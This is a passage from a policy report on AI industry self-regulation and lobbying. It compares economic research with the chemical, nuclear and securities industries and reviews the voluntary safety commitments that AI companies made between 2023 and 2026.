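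Studies of whole industries have had slightly more success. Grier, Munger and Roberts (1994), in *The Determinants of Industry Political Activity, 1978–1986*, added up the donations that companies in 124 industries made to candidates through political action committees, the funds that American companies set up for this purpose. They found that political activity rose with concentration up to a concentration ratio of about 70%, then fell. Concentration helped predict whether companies donated, but not how much.

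Grier and colleagues suggested that firms in very concentrated industries have enough control over their markets to do without the government's help. This explanation doesn't fit AI very well, because the leading developers face new challengers and depend on official decisions about chips, exports and contracts. Donations are also a fairly small part of corporate political spending. Among the companies that Hansen and colleagues studied, those that lobbied spent an average of more than $1 million each, while donations through political action committees averaged about $150,000.

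Hansen and colleagues' explanation is that firms often want something for themselves alone, such as a government contract or a favourable decision by a regulator. Free-riding isn't a problem then, since no competitor shares the benefit. Anthropic, for example, would have had the same reason to negotiate the release of its frozen models in June 2026 whether it had five competitors or 50. Olson's theory can therefore be correct about collective benefits but explain only part of what lobbyists do.

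### Lobbying alone or through an association

Concentration may affect how companies lobby more than how much they lobby. In *Competition and Political Organization*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2011) used the reports on trade policy that American lobbyists were required to file with the Senate from 1999 to 2001. They matched nearly 3,450 companies and associations to their industries and calculated the share of each industry's lobbying spending that came from individual firms.

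Bombardini and Trebbi found that individual firms paid for more than 90% of the lobbying in about half of industries, and associations did so in 15% to 20%. Firms in concentrated industries were more likely to lobby alone. Where the four largest firms' share of output was 10 percentage points higher, individual firms' share of the lobbying was about 1.4 points higher. This effect roughly halved, and was only weakly significant, when they also accounted for other signs of competition.

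A stronger result was that firms lobbied together more in industries whose products are close substitutes. A firm that wins a tariff on its own product gains little if customers switch to another domestic brand. It would rather have a tariff on everything the industry's foreign rivals sell, which an association is well suited to request.

Bombardini and Trebbi find that competitive industries rely most on associations to lobby. They present this as a challenge to Olson, because free-riding should be worst in those industries, but the conflict is smaller than it looks. Olson also expected large firms in concentrated markets to act alone. In addition, the study measures how an industry divides its lobbying between associations and individual firms, so even if free-riding had stopped most of an industry's lobbying, an association could still do the little that remained.

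There are few AI developers, which favours lobbying alone, but many customers can switch from one company's model to another's, which favours joint lobbying. We would therefore expect developers to do both, and they do. The figures behind this come from manufacturers lobbying about trade 25 years ago, so they are only a rough guide. Still, banning a joint AI body from lobbying would probably leave much of the industry's lobbying in place.

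### What happens to lobbying after a merger

*Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) compares companies' lobbying and campaign donations before and after they merged, using American data from 1999 to 2017. Comparing concentrated industries with competitive ones would make it hard to isolate the effect of concentration, because industries differ in many ways besides the number of firms.

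A merged company will spend more on lobbying than either of its parts did. To avoid counting this as an increase, the researchers grouped companies that would eventually merge with each other and added up their lobbying from the start. Most of the roughly 12,000 groups contained a single company that never merged with another in the sample. The researchers then used two methods. One followed each group over time, adjusting for its size, its industry's trends and the election calendar. The other used waves of mergers across the economy, which affected some companies more than others.

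After an average merger, the companies spent $70,000 to $180,000 more on lobbying every half-year, an increase of roughly 15% to 35%. The effect was larger for big companies and for mergers within one industry. Mergers also made companies about 1.5 to 2 percentage points more likely to set up their first in-house lobbying team. Only 8% of companies had lobbied at the start. Spending by trade associations also rose. The effects on campaign donations were smaller and less certain.

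Cowgill and colleagues explain the increase with a model of two competitors that both benefit from a favourable rule. Competition forces them to pass some of the benefit on to customers through lower prices. After a merger they can keep more of it, so the rule is worth more to them. In one simple case of the model, the merged company obtains a rule 25% more favourable than the two rivals would have, and puts 56% more into lobbying.

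Companies choose when to merge, so something else may have caused both the mergers and the lobbying. Cowgill and colleagues checked for two such causes. They found little sign that companies had increased their lobbying in the six months before a merger to get it approved, and no sign that merged companies faced greater political risk afterwards. These checks make the study more convincing than a comparison between industries, but it is a working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed.

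They also cite a 2023 study by Nolan McCarty and Sepehr Shahshahani that found no strong link between how concentrated an industry was and how concentrated its lobbying was. The two results are compatible because if a merger leads every firm in an industry to lobby harder, total lobbying rises but the largest firm's share of it may stay the same.

A column on VoxEU, where economists summarise their work, discusses the merger research and suggests that merger guidelines could take lobbying power into account. This change would help with AI only if officials also looked at investments, because the leading developers have mostly formed ties without merging.

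### Frontier developers and their investors

Counts of frontier developers vary. David Sacks counts two leaders and Andrew Ferguson four. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, but Amazon and Microsoft matter at least as much for their data centres as for their own models, and xAI isn't a member. Including Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot would raise the count further. The difference matters in the cartel model, where going from two firms to six raises the threshold from 0.53 to 0.67.

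Carvão, Atir and Ancheva (2025), in *A Dynamic Governance Model for AI*, argue that only the biggest companies can afford the computing power needed to develop large models. They expect this to remain true even if basic models become cheap commodities, because reasoning models also use a lot of computing power when they answer questions. They propose rotating the leadership of a standards body so that no one company dominates it. Rotation would protect companies such as OpenAI and Google from each other, but they could still use the body to pursue a shared interest at the public's expense.

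The developers are also linked by investments and supply deals. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of it. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sell it computing power, although Google also competes with it directly. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, has invested in OpenAI, and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

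Google's connections go far beyond AI. In *Google's hidden empire*, Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson (2025) counted more than 6,000 companies that Google had acquired, supported or invested in. The total overstates Google's control, because "supported" covers much weaker ties than ownership, but it also shows how many connections a list of completed mergers can miss.

These ties could affect a safety pact in opposite ways. An investor with stakes in two rival developers gains little when one takes customers from the other, so it may prefer that they don't race. A company that sells chips or computing power to all the developers loses sales if they slow down together. Nvidia is in both positions, but selling chips is its main business. That may be one reason Jensen Huang opposed a supervised testing body that several of his customers wanted.

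### Open-weight rivals

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggests the gap was still short in July 2026.

Rivals this close limit what the leading developers can do together. If the leaders formed a cartel and raised prices, some customers would switch to open models. If they paused for six months while the open developers were three months behind, the open developers could be ahead for the second half of the pause. Oil producers have had a similar problem. *OPEC as a cartel*, an online tutorial on the economics of oil, describes how American shale oil made it harder for OPEC to control prices, and how OPEC then formed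 a larger group with Russia and other producers.

But the gap might not stay at three months. Some open developers may distill the leaders' models, and others copy published methods. If the leaders stopped releasing better models, they would have less to copy and probably slow down too. Nobody knows by how much, but the amount would greatly affect how long a pause could usefully last.

An industry body could try to include the open developers, as OPEC did with Russia. But each new member would make an agreement harder to keep, and companies that sell access to closed models have different interests from those that give models away. The planned Standards Authority expects to leave many open developers out of its first assessments. Leaving them out makes it easier for the founders to agree, but the agreement then doesn't cover the companies that could most easily undercut it.

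### Lobbying and election money

The companies' political spending doesn't closely follow their importance in AI. Meta reported about $24 million of federal lobbying in 2024, compared with $1.76 million for OpenAI and $720,000 for Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $3 million in 2025. Meta's total also covers privacy, child safety, competition law and many other issues, so it doesn't show how much the company spent on AI policy. But Meta already has a large lobbying operation that it can use when an AI bill comes up.

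Election spending has grown even faster, on both sides of the debate over AI rules. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, began in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. It supports candidates who prefer light national rules to differing state laws. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own political committees. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

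These sums are close to what Olson would expect from a small group. Anthropic and Meta didn't wait for the rest of the industry to contribute. The companies and investors with the most at stake found it worthwhile to pay even without an association to collect dues from everyone else.

The companies were also spending some of their lobbying money to defeat one another. Cowgill and colleagues note that mergers could reduce lobbying where firms want opposite rules, because the merged firms would stop lobbying against each other. An industry body could have the same effect on AI developers. If they agreed on a common position, legislators would hear fewer companies pointing out the flaws in each other's proposals.

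That would be a loss, since rival companies are among the few critics who know enough to find those flaws. But a divided industry can also block useful rules. Meta and Nvidia's opposition seems to have helped stop the White House's plan for a supervised testing body, and a united industry might have got it through. The effect of unity depends largely on what the members would agree on. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably find it easier to support a rule that mainly burdened Meta and the open developers than one that delayed their own next models.

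## When firms keep a collective bargain

Rivals can hold one another to an agreement by threatening to go back to racing, but this does little to deter a company that expects to win the race. A government can threaten that if the companies don't do enough voluntarily, it will impose a rule that costs them more. Economists have worked out roughly how much voluntary effort this threat can produce if the companies believe it.

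### What a threat of legislation is worth

The usual starting point is a model by Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, of a regulator and a polluter who bargain while a possible law hangs over them. In its simplest form, a firm that has so far done nothing can accept a deal or refuse it. If it refuses, the legislature may or may not pass a rule. A firm that cares only about its average costs will accept a deal as long as

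voluntary cost ≤ probability of legislation × cost of the legal rule

Suppose a rule would cost a firm $500 million. If the firm thinks the rule has a 60% chance of passing, it has reason to spend up to $300 million on voluntary efforts to avert it. If it thinks the chance is 10%, it has reason to spend only up to $50 million.

These are upper limits, and a firm that bargains well will do less. The regulator has a lower limit, below which it would rather take its chances with the legislature. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, show that in their version of the model there is always room for a deal between the two limits, partly because each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. If costs rise with the square of effort, for example, $300 million buys about 77% of what the law would have required. Going to the legislature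 would have produced all of it 60% of the time and nothing otherwise. It would also have used staff time and political capital, so a sensible official might well prefer the deal.

A stronger threat of legislation generally leads firms to make more effort, according to an earlier working paper, Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997). If legislation is likely enough, firms' effort under the deal can even reach the level that is best for society, though this is not guaranteed.

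Lobbying therefore weakens voluntary promises as well as laws. If an industry campaign cuts the chance of the $500 million rule from 60% to 40%, the highest cost the firm will accept voluntarily falls from $300 million to $200 million. An industry body that writes safety commitments while fighting safety bills weakens its members' reason to honour those commitments.

A firm can also weaken the threat of legislation by regulating itself early. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the firm can act before the regulator offers it a deal. Its early effort leaves less for a law to achieve, so the regulator doesn't try as hard to get one. Suppose a law would bring the firm's total cost to $500 million, and spending $20 million up front lowers the chance of a law from 60% to 50%. The highest total cost the firm will accept in a deal then falls from $300 million to $260 million (half of $500 million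 plus half of $20 million). They find that such self-regulation makes society worse off if the regulator then negotiates a deal, but better off if the regulator can only legislate. This result depends on their assumption that the regulator's effort changes the chance of a law. If it changes the strictness of the law instead, early self-regulation makes no difference to society's welfare.

Developers have reasons besides avoiding regulation to do voluntary safety work, such as pleasing customers and recruits, so treating all of it as a ploy would be unfair. But if officials ease the pressure because companies look responsible, the companies may do less.

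The model also assumes that a firm keeps its promises. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that anyone notices a breach, and the legislature takes up the rule only if someone does. Cheating then costs the firm $150 million on average (half of 60% of $500 million), so it will keep only promises that cost less than that. Halving the chance of detection lowers this limit as much as halving the chance of a law would.

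### Free-riding under a shared threat

A government usually threatens a whole industry with legislation, and each firm would like the others to do the work needed to avoid it. Segerson and Miceli thought this could make an agreement less likely. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2003) reached a more hopeful conclusion, which they illustrate with two identical firms.

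Each firm earns $100 if it emits 10 units of pollution. Cutting emissions costs it the square of the number of units cut, so a cut of 2 units costs $4. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16. If the firms don't achieve this voluntarily, the regulator will impose a tax of $4 a unit, which would make each firm cut 2 units and leave it with $64. Firms that volunteer share the whole reduction equally.

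| | Firm B takes part | Firm B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A takes part | $96 each | A earns $84, B earns $100 |
| Firm A stays out | A earns $100, B earns $84 | $64 each |

A does better by staying out if B takes part, but by taking part if B stays out, because it then earns $84 rather than the $64 it would earn under the tax. One firm therefore makes the whole cut while the other free-rides, and the industry still meets the target. This wastes some money, because one firm cutting 4 units spends $16, while two firms cutting 2 units each would spend $8 in total. With a tougher target of 12 units, a firm acting alone would earn $36, the same as under the tax, so it might not take part.

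Dawson and Segerson's result depends on pollution adding up across firms, so a regulator doesn't mind much which factory cuts its emissions. But if one AI developer tests its models twice as carefully, a rival's untested model is no safer. A safety agreement would therefore need nearly every developer with dangerous models to take part.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American opinion of the chemical industry was already falling, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of people with a favourable view dropped from 30% to 14%. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. Careless companies therefore damaged the reputation of careful ones, and in 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made all its members adopt the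 Responsible Care programme.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what procedures a company should have, but not how much pollution it should cut. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Each member graded itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association said it would expel persistent offenders, but it had never done so.

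King and Lenox tested whether this gentle pressure worked. They used the emissions data that 3,606 American chemical facilities had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency for 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and type of product.

The companies that joined tended to be large and well known, and to pollute more than similar companies. In King and Lenox's simpler comparisons, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for fixed differences between companies or facilities. That stricter test relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it isn't strong evidence either way. Overall, there is weak evidence that the programme did harm and none that it helped.

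The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Progress sped up after 1990, but members of Responsible Care improved no faster than they had before the programme began. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. Alternatively, members may have reported their emissions more honestly to begin with.

Later research on pollution also produced unfavorable results. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using statistical methods designed to correct for companies choosing whether to join. Several estimates in a working version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, showed members' plants emitting 7% to 9% more pollution relative to their output.

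The results seem to have been different for serious accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a separate study by the same two economists, reported fewer accidents at members' plants. One plausible reason is that a company bears much of the loss from an explosion at its own plant, whereas its pollution harms its neighbours.

The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, eventually accepted that self-grading wasn't enough. From 2005, members had to hire outside certifiers, who visited their headquarters and a sample of their facilities, and the association began publishing individual companies' performance data, as Quality Digest explained at the time. These changes should have removed much of the problem.

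*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* compares 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010, and finds that certification made no statistically discernible difference to emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, makes the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also finds no significant effect. Studies like these can miss a modest improvement, especially in rare events such as serious accidents. But the certifiers mainly checked that a company had a proper management system. A company could pass without reducing its emissions, because the standard still didn't say how much they had to fall.

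The programme continues. In its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024*, the American Chemistry Council says that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits. It reports that since 2017 members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45%, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%. The council points out that the number of facilities reporting those pollutants rose by 14%. These are the council's own figures, with no comparison with non-members, so they don't show what the programme achieved.

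### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The American nuclear industry had its own disaster in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Its system works roughly like this:

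1. **Peer inspection.** About every two years, a team spends a couple of weeks at each plant. The team includes experienced people on loan from other operators, who watch control-room shifts and maintenance work and question the staff.
2. **A rating.** INPO discusses the weaknesses with the plant's managers and its chief executive, then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.
3. **An audience of chief executives.** INPO shows the ratings to the heads of all the operators at a private annual meeting, so the executive responsible for the worst plant has to sit among people who know it.
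4. **Insurance.** Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators own jointly, insures their plants against damage. It requires INPO membership and takes the ratings into account in its premiums.
5. **A regulator.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs its own inspections and can fine an operator or shut down a reactor. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

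The operators also share the cost of a catastrophe. If the damages from an accident exceed the plant's own liability insurance, federal law makes every operator contribute up to roughly $160 million for each reactor it runs. This gives each company a financial reason to lend engineers to inspect other companies' plants.

The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of embarrassing firms into compliance. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, criticised the plant's management for years without much result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board of directors in early 1988, and the company's two top executives soon left. The directors had good reason to listen because the plant was already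 closed and losing money.

King and Lenox cite a 1994 study by the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Unexpected automatic shutdowns, a common measure of reactor safety, fell from about seven a year at a typical American reactor in 1980 to about one a year by the early 1990s. The decline can't be credited entirely to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and an operator loses revenue whenever a reactor stops. There are no American operators outside INPO to compare with its members, so the evidence that it succeeded is less rigorous than the evidence that Responsible Care failed.

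INPO has also missed safety problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through almost the whole thickness of the reactor vessel's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the corrosion in time. The public can't easily judge how often this happens, because INPO keeps its plant reports confidential. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more candid with inspectors, but it means outsiders have to trust both organisations.

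### What AI developers could borrow from nuclear power

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons for AI from nuclear power and four from aviation. They think industry consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum can do valuable safety work with their members' expertise and money. The study is fairly sympathetic to the companies, but two of its seven recommendations are for national regulators.

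Some features of INPO would suit AI well. There are even fewer frontier developers than nuclear operators, and an accident at one would damage the others' reputations. Ranking the developers' safety practices in front of their chief executives would cost almost nothing, and the executives are competitive, so a low ranking would probably push them to improve.

The peer inspections would be much harder to copy. In INPO's early decades, most American utilities sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by regulators, so an operator could show its problems to another without losing customers. A Google engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn things that are very valuable to Google. The developers would need inspectors who didn't work for a competitor, and there are few of them.

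An INPO team also knows fairly well what a good plant looks like, because reactors change slowly and inspectors can compare dozens of them on the same measures. AI testers have no agreed measures, and the systems they examine may be obsolete by the next visit. Most importantly, no federal agency can routinely shut down a dangerous AI operation the way the NRC can close a plant, and the freeze on Anthropic's models didn't follow from an inspection.

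Insurance might be easier to arrange than peer inspection. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers can do most to improve safety where accidents are catastrophic and mainly hurt people who aren't the company's customers. Competition gives a company little reason to prevent such accidents, and the company may not have enough money to pay for the damage. But Trout doesn't expect the right kind of insurance to appear by itself. He suggests that the law require cover for catastrophic risks only, and encourage one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. He would not let a developer set up its own private insurer instead.

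A mutual insurer would give developers one of the best reasons nuclear operators have to inspect one another, because each developer would pay towards the others' accidents. The insurer would probably have to guess at its premiums at first, because there are no past catastrophes to base them on. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although he says it didn't fund the research.

### The 2023 White House commitments

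AI companies began making collective promises in July 2023, when seven of them signed the Biden administration's voluntary commitments. Eight more signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The promises were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

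Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to find out whether the 16 companies had kept their word. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed 75.6% of the time. The whole team resolved their disagreements.

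The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple did worst with 13.3%.

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Seven companies that signed in July 2023 | 69.0% |
| Eight companies that signed in September 2023 | 44.6% |
| Six members of the Frontier Model Forum | 74.4% |
| Ten companies outside the Forum | 40.7% |

The Forum's members took the top six places. Membership itself helped them on one of the 30 questions, about sharing information on risks, but this explains only about 3 points of a 34-point gap. The members are also the companies with the most money, the largest safety teams and the most reason to look responsible. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories were already doing more of what they committed to. Nobody can tell from these scores whether the Forum or the commitments changed anything.

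The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17% according to the paper's abstract. (The figure in its results section is 22.9%, but the abstract's figure fits the paper's scores for individual companies.) Eleven companies published nothing that earned a point. A low score doesn't prove bad security, since a company may sensibly keep its defences secret. Some signatories also barely train models, so they have few weights to protect.

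That excuse doesn't apply to the next weakest area, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, where the average score was 34.4% and eight companies scored zero. A reward programme only works if people know about it, so a company that had one would presumably have published it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

By contrast, all 16 companies described what their models could do, which they would want to do anyway to sell them. The average score for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92.2%, but half the companies got the points automatically because they didn't make models that generate either.

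Scoring only public evidence makes the study fair in one way, because each company controls what it publishes. But a company that publishes a lot can outscore one that is more careful and publishes less. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for good steps even if the company was doing something contradictory elsewhere, so some scores may be too high.

Their main criticism is that the White House appointed nobody to check on the companies and didn't ask them to report back. They suggest that signatories should publish what they have done within about six months. The commitments also carried no penalty, though there was some threat of regulation at first, since President Biden issued an executive order on AI three months after the first companies signed. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, just after the study's evidence ends, so the scores don't show how well companies kept their promises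 once that threat was gone.

### The Seoul commitments and Anthropic's pause pledge

The companies' next promises were more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. Four more companies joined later.

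METR had counted published frameworks from 12 companies by March 2025, a month after the deadline in the Seoul commitments. These included all the leading American developers, though xAI had published only a draft. The remaining eight signatories faced no formal consequence because the commitments had no monitor or penalty. The deadline made it easy to see who was late, which was more than the 2023 commitments had achieved, but it tested only whether a company had published a document.

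Anthropic was the first developer to promise to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough, in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. It replaced the policy with a new version in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's reason is a serious one. A developer that pauses alone may achieve nothing except letting a less careful rival overtake it, whereas a firm that volunteers alone in Dawson and Segerson's example at least achieves the target. But this was just as true in 2023, and a pledge that applies only when a company is comfortably ahead will not restrain it in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

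Anthropic didn't break its old policy, because it changed the policy openly. It is harder to say whether the new policy is compatible with what Anthropic promised in Seoul, and no organisation has the job of deciding. California comes closest to making such promises binding. Under its transparency law, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and explain any important change, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The developer can still rewrite the framework. If Zvi Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic keeps a separate framework for California, the state may be able to enforce only that one.

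### The White House accord and the Paris call

The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 improves on the earlier promises in one respect, because it specifies who should check compliance. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), describes four layers. A company sets up controls to stop its models from doing things such as hacking into other systems. An internal team verifies that the controls work, and then an outside auditor does the same. An independent committee of the company's board reads both sets of findings and makes managers fix any problems.

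This is stronger than Responsible Care was in its first 15 years, when members graded themselves, and looks much like Responsible Care after 2005. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work, and the company chooses and pays the auditor. A company that sets itself a weak standard can still get a good report. Baker Botts notes that commentators have questioned how strict and clear the controls are.

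The accord has no formal penalty, although President Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission could penalize a breach indirectly, because it can act against companies that deceive the public about their practices. It is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order. But this threat covers false claims about safety, so a company can avoid it by claiming less.

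The administration has also weakened the threat of legislation. It has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal laws, according to Baker Botts, and prefers what Trump called "tremendous self-policing". In the model, that brings the probability of a new law close to zero while Trump can veto one, and a threat with no chance of being carried out would not make firms do anything they wouldn't do anyway. The companies may still honour the accord because they fear lawsuits, state laws, bad publicity or a different Congress, but the government that negotiated it gives them little reason to.

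The Paris call for AI safety and security followed in November. According to BetaKit, a Canadian technology publication, six governments signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut down systems that go wrong. They also agreed to develop and follow common technical standards.

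The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. These absences matter more than they would in a pollution agreement, because a shutdown promise protects people only from the systems of the companies that made it. The two governments with the most power over frontier developers have also taken on no duty to enforce the promise, and BetaKit reported that it wasn't yet clear how anyone would enforce it.

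| Commitment | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Nobody officially | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Nobody officially | None |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 to February 2026 | Anthropic | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Auditors that each company hires, and a committee of its board | None in the accord, but the Federal Trade Commission can pursue deceptive claims |
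| Paris call, November 2026 | Some independent testing, with no monitor named in BetaKit's report | None announced |

The EU's code of practice is also voluntary, but the AI Office checks on signatories, and fines under the AI Act back the code.

### Conditions that recur where commitments held

King and Lenox compared the two older industries and suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". They have to be outsiders because insiders may go easy on a colleague or use the rules against a rival, and they have to know enough to recognise a failure. Responsible Care met neither condition at first. After 2005 its outside certifiers were better informed, but they had no demanding target to enforce and no power to shut anything down.

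INPO's inspectors understood the work, and a bad rating could reach an insurer or regulator that would make the company pay for it. Every operator belonged, and each had a financial stake in the others' safety. The German accident-insurance associations and FINRA combine compulsory membership, inspections and penalties in much the same way, under a public supervisor.

Nuclear operators also gained very little by cheating, since a utility that skimped on maintenance couldn't take its neighbour's customers. This condition is the hardest to reproduce in AI, because a developer that skips a month of testing might take customers from its rivals. Keeping developers honest would therefore require a larger penalty, or a better chance of detection, than keeping nuclear operators honest did.

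There are too few cases to say which of these conditions mattered most, or whether a bargain could survive without one of them. But the developers' own record fits the pattern. They have mostly kept promises that were easy to keep or that helped them sell their products, such as describing what a model can do. The promise to stop was the hardest to keep, and Anthropic gave it up when competition tightened.

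## Membership, votes, money and disclosure: charter rules that restrain lobbying

When Anthropic changed its policy, it changed only its own promise. Developers would have more to gain from influencing a joint body with real powers, and the people who write its charter can make that easier or harder. They first need to know how AI companies succeed in influencing officials.

### The channels a charter has to address

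The most detailed evidence comes from 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held in January and February 2024, in which agenda-setting and direct advocacy came up most often. The interviewees were two current or former congressional staff, five academics and other researchers, six people at American civil society organisations, and four think-tank experts in the EU and Britain. The sample wasn't random, and the team approached nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

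One interviewee thought "industry consensus" was by far the biggest channel, because governments often defer to it. Two others said large companies may have more control than small ones over a trade association's decisions. If they are right, a big developer can have its position presented to officials as the view of the whole industry, and a standards body would be even better for this than a trade association. One of those two interviewees also suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing down the work of AI standards bodies.

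Seven interviews also raised the influence of status, meaning officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives, and seven raised influence through the media.

Wei and colleagues recommend building more expertise in government and civil society, providing independent funding, tightening ethics rules, increasing transparency, and giving civil society access before anyone has drafted a proposal. A charter could include versions of most of these. But most of the interviewees doubted that transparency requirements would be enough, and one expected the disclosure of lobbyists' meetings to help only slightly. Many thought there was little anyone could do about cultural influences such as status.

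The study is now dated. In early 2024, no interviewee suggested that companies were trying to gain influence through the structure of regulatory institutions, but by September 2026 three developers were planning an institution of their own. Only three interviews discussed the use of AI rules against competitors, which is now the main complaint of the chair of the Federal Trade Commission.

Later evidence is mostly journalism. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. Austin (2026) complains in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials are making the important decisions in backroom meetings. Her article is an opinion piece, but Zuckerberg's reported advice is a good example of what she means. A charter can do very little about a conversation between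 a chief executive and a president.

### Keeping the regulator apart from the lobbyist

Until 1996, the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, ran the Nasdaq stock market and also policed its dealers. Dealers earn the spread, which is the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell a share. Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks, dealers almost never quoted odd eighths, such as $20⅛. This kept the spread at 25 cents or more when it could have been 12.5 cents.

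In August 1996, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported that the association had failed to look properly into signs of this pricing habit, while putting a lot of effort into disciplining small traders who used an automated system to profit from the dealers' slow quotes. Dealers also sat on the committees that handled disciplinary cases. The SEC concluded that they had too much influence over their own regulator.

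The association had already begun to move regulation into a separate subsidiary, on the advice of a committee led by the former senator Warren Rudman. Its settlement with the SEC added professional hearing officers and gave people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its governing boards. The association also had to spend an extra $100 million on supervision over five years. It later sold Nasdaq.

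Spreads fell by about 30% in 1997, but mainly because new SEC rules made dealers display their customers' better offers. So the case is good evidence that combining the two roles did harm, but weaker evidence of how much separating them helped. Separation also didn't stop the regulator from lobbying for itself. In 2012 FINRA supported a US House bill that could have put investment advisers under its supervision.

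An AI standards body could leave representing the industry to a separate organisation, as the nuclear operators do. Officials would then know whether they were hearing from a technical body or from the industry's advocates. The Frontier Model Forum says that it has the tax status of a business league and does not lobby. But its brief on incident reporting recommended narrower duties for its own members, so a useful charter would have to define lobbying as any unrequested advice on the members' legal obligations.

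Under that definition, the body's engineers might notice a mistake in a bill and be unable to warn anyone. The charter could let them answer officials' questions in writing and publish the answers. Members could get around the rule by arranging for a friendly official to ask the question, but the public could at least read what the body said.

### A vote packed with steel-company recruits

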